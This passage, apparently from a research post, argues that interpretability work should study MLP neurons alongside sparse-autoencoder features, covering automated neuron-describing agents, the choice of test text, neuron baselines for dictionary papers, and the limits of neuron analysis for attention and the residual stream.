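Few people would read a million neuron descriptions, let alone test them, so Cammarata's proposal depends on AI agents. Tigges and colleagues have shown that agents can experiment on neurons and write descriptions that predict when they fire. But agents alone aren't a reason to study neurons instead of SAE features. In 2024 Goodfire proposed "interpreter agents" that would form a hypothesis about an SAE feature, test it with new text or by ablation, and repeat until they understood the feature.

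One advantage of studying neurons is that results can accumulate. A neuron stays the same until someone changes the model, so a second team can correct or extend the first team's description. When researchers retrain a dictionary, many of the old features may have no counterpart in the new one, and the work on those features is lost. It is also harder to interpret a failed experiment on a feature, because either the description could be wrong or the dictionary could be flawed.

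The agents will need to record more than the text that makes a neuron fire. The descriptions Shone and Dunlap looked up had missed the word "John" because they covered only inputs. Goodfire's automated labels for some of its most influential SAE features had a similar problem. They named the punctuation or special token where the feature was active but missed the information it carried about the context. Goel and colleagues found that seeing which later features a unit connects to helped a model predict the unit's effects. A useful entry for a neuron would therefore describe its inputs and outputs for each pole, and the later neurons that respond to it.

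The choice of text limits all of this work, an objection that testingthewaters raised to Goodfire's neuron research in November 2026. testingthewaters asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and "glitch" tokens and sequences, which make models behave strangely. The proposed tests also cover system prompts and the documents that companies use to shape a model's character.

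The post also proposes testing whether we learn more about a model's behavior from an explanation than from reading the prompt. Suppose a judge can predict a model's response 70 percent of the time from the prompt alone and 71 percent when also given neuron descriptions. The descriptions would have added almost nothing, even if they predicted the neurons' activity with 95 percent accuracy. Neither Goodfire's results nor the usual scores for SAE features show whether explanations pass this test.

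The objection is at least as serious for dictionaries. Goodfire found that an SAE trained on ordinary web text worked less well for chat than one trained on conversations. It suspected that many features that matter in chat occur on special tokens absent from web text. Mixing in more kinds of data produced a wider range of features, but also more that rarely or never fired, and the features seemed less suitable for steering. Covering an unusual kind of text may therefore require retraining the dictionary.

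### Neuron baselines in every SAE paper

Comparing each new dictionary with neurons is worthwhile whichever side is right. Arora and colleagues showed that a poor choice of baseline had made neurons look much worse than they were. If neurons do as well as a new dictionary, other researchers can avoid training one, and if neurons do worse, the dictionary's designers have better evidence than they had before.

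Comparing a transcoder with neurons takes little extra work because the model already computes the neuron activations. The comparison is harder for an SAE on the residual stream, since its features can reflect attention and every earlier MLP layer. A fair baseline would include neurons from all of those layers, and probably J-lens directions too.

Papers on neurons should likewise compare them with dictionaries and simpler methods. Shone and Dunlap's main detection results, for instance, leave out SAE features. Their audits also use model organisms, which Nanda and colleagues consider artificial enough that results may not carry over to real cases. A follow-up study could therefore test neurons on a model whose misbehavior nobody planned, such as one from the incidents Anthropic now investigates.

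### Where the neuron argument does not reach

The case for neurons concerns MLP layers and leaves attention unexplained. When Llama predicts "have" after "The secretaries near the cars", neurons can show how the model turns "plural" into a verb form, but not why attention brought that information from "secretaries" rather than "cars". Transcoders don't solve this either, because attribution graphs take the model's attention patterns as given. If neurons turn out to be good enough for MLP layers, the effort saved on transcoders would most naturally go to attention.

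The residual stream also needs its own tools, because the sum of what attention and many neurons write to it can represent something that no single part represents. Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship program were still developing dictionaries in 2026. In June, for example, *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) described a variant for whole turns of a conversation.

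Studying neurons could make residual-stream dictionaries more useful. Goodfire noticed that some SAE features steered the model reliably while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Its researchers guessed that the model writes some concepts in several layers, including layers after the one the SAE reads. If layers share an approximately fixed basis, as Shone and Dunlap report, this is easy to check by comparing the feature's decoder vector with the output vectors of neurons throughout the model. A model the size of Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, and the best match among that many random vectors would have a cosine similarity of about 0.07. A neuron that scored 0.3 would therefore be a good candidate for writing the concept, and ablating it would show whether it does.
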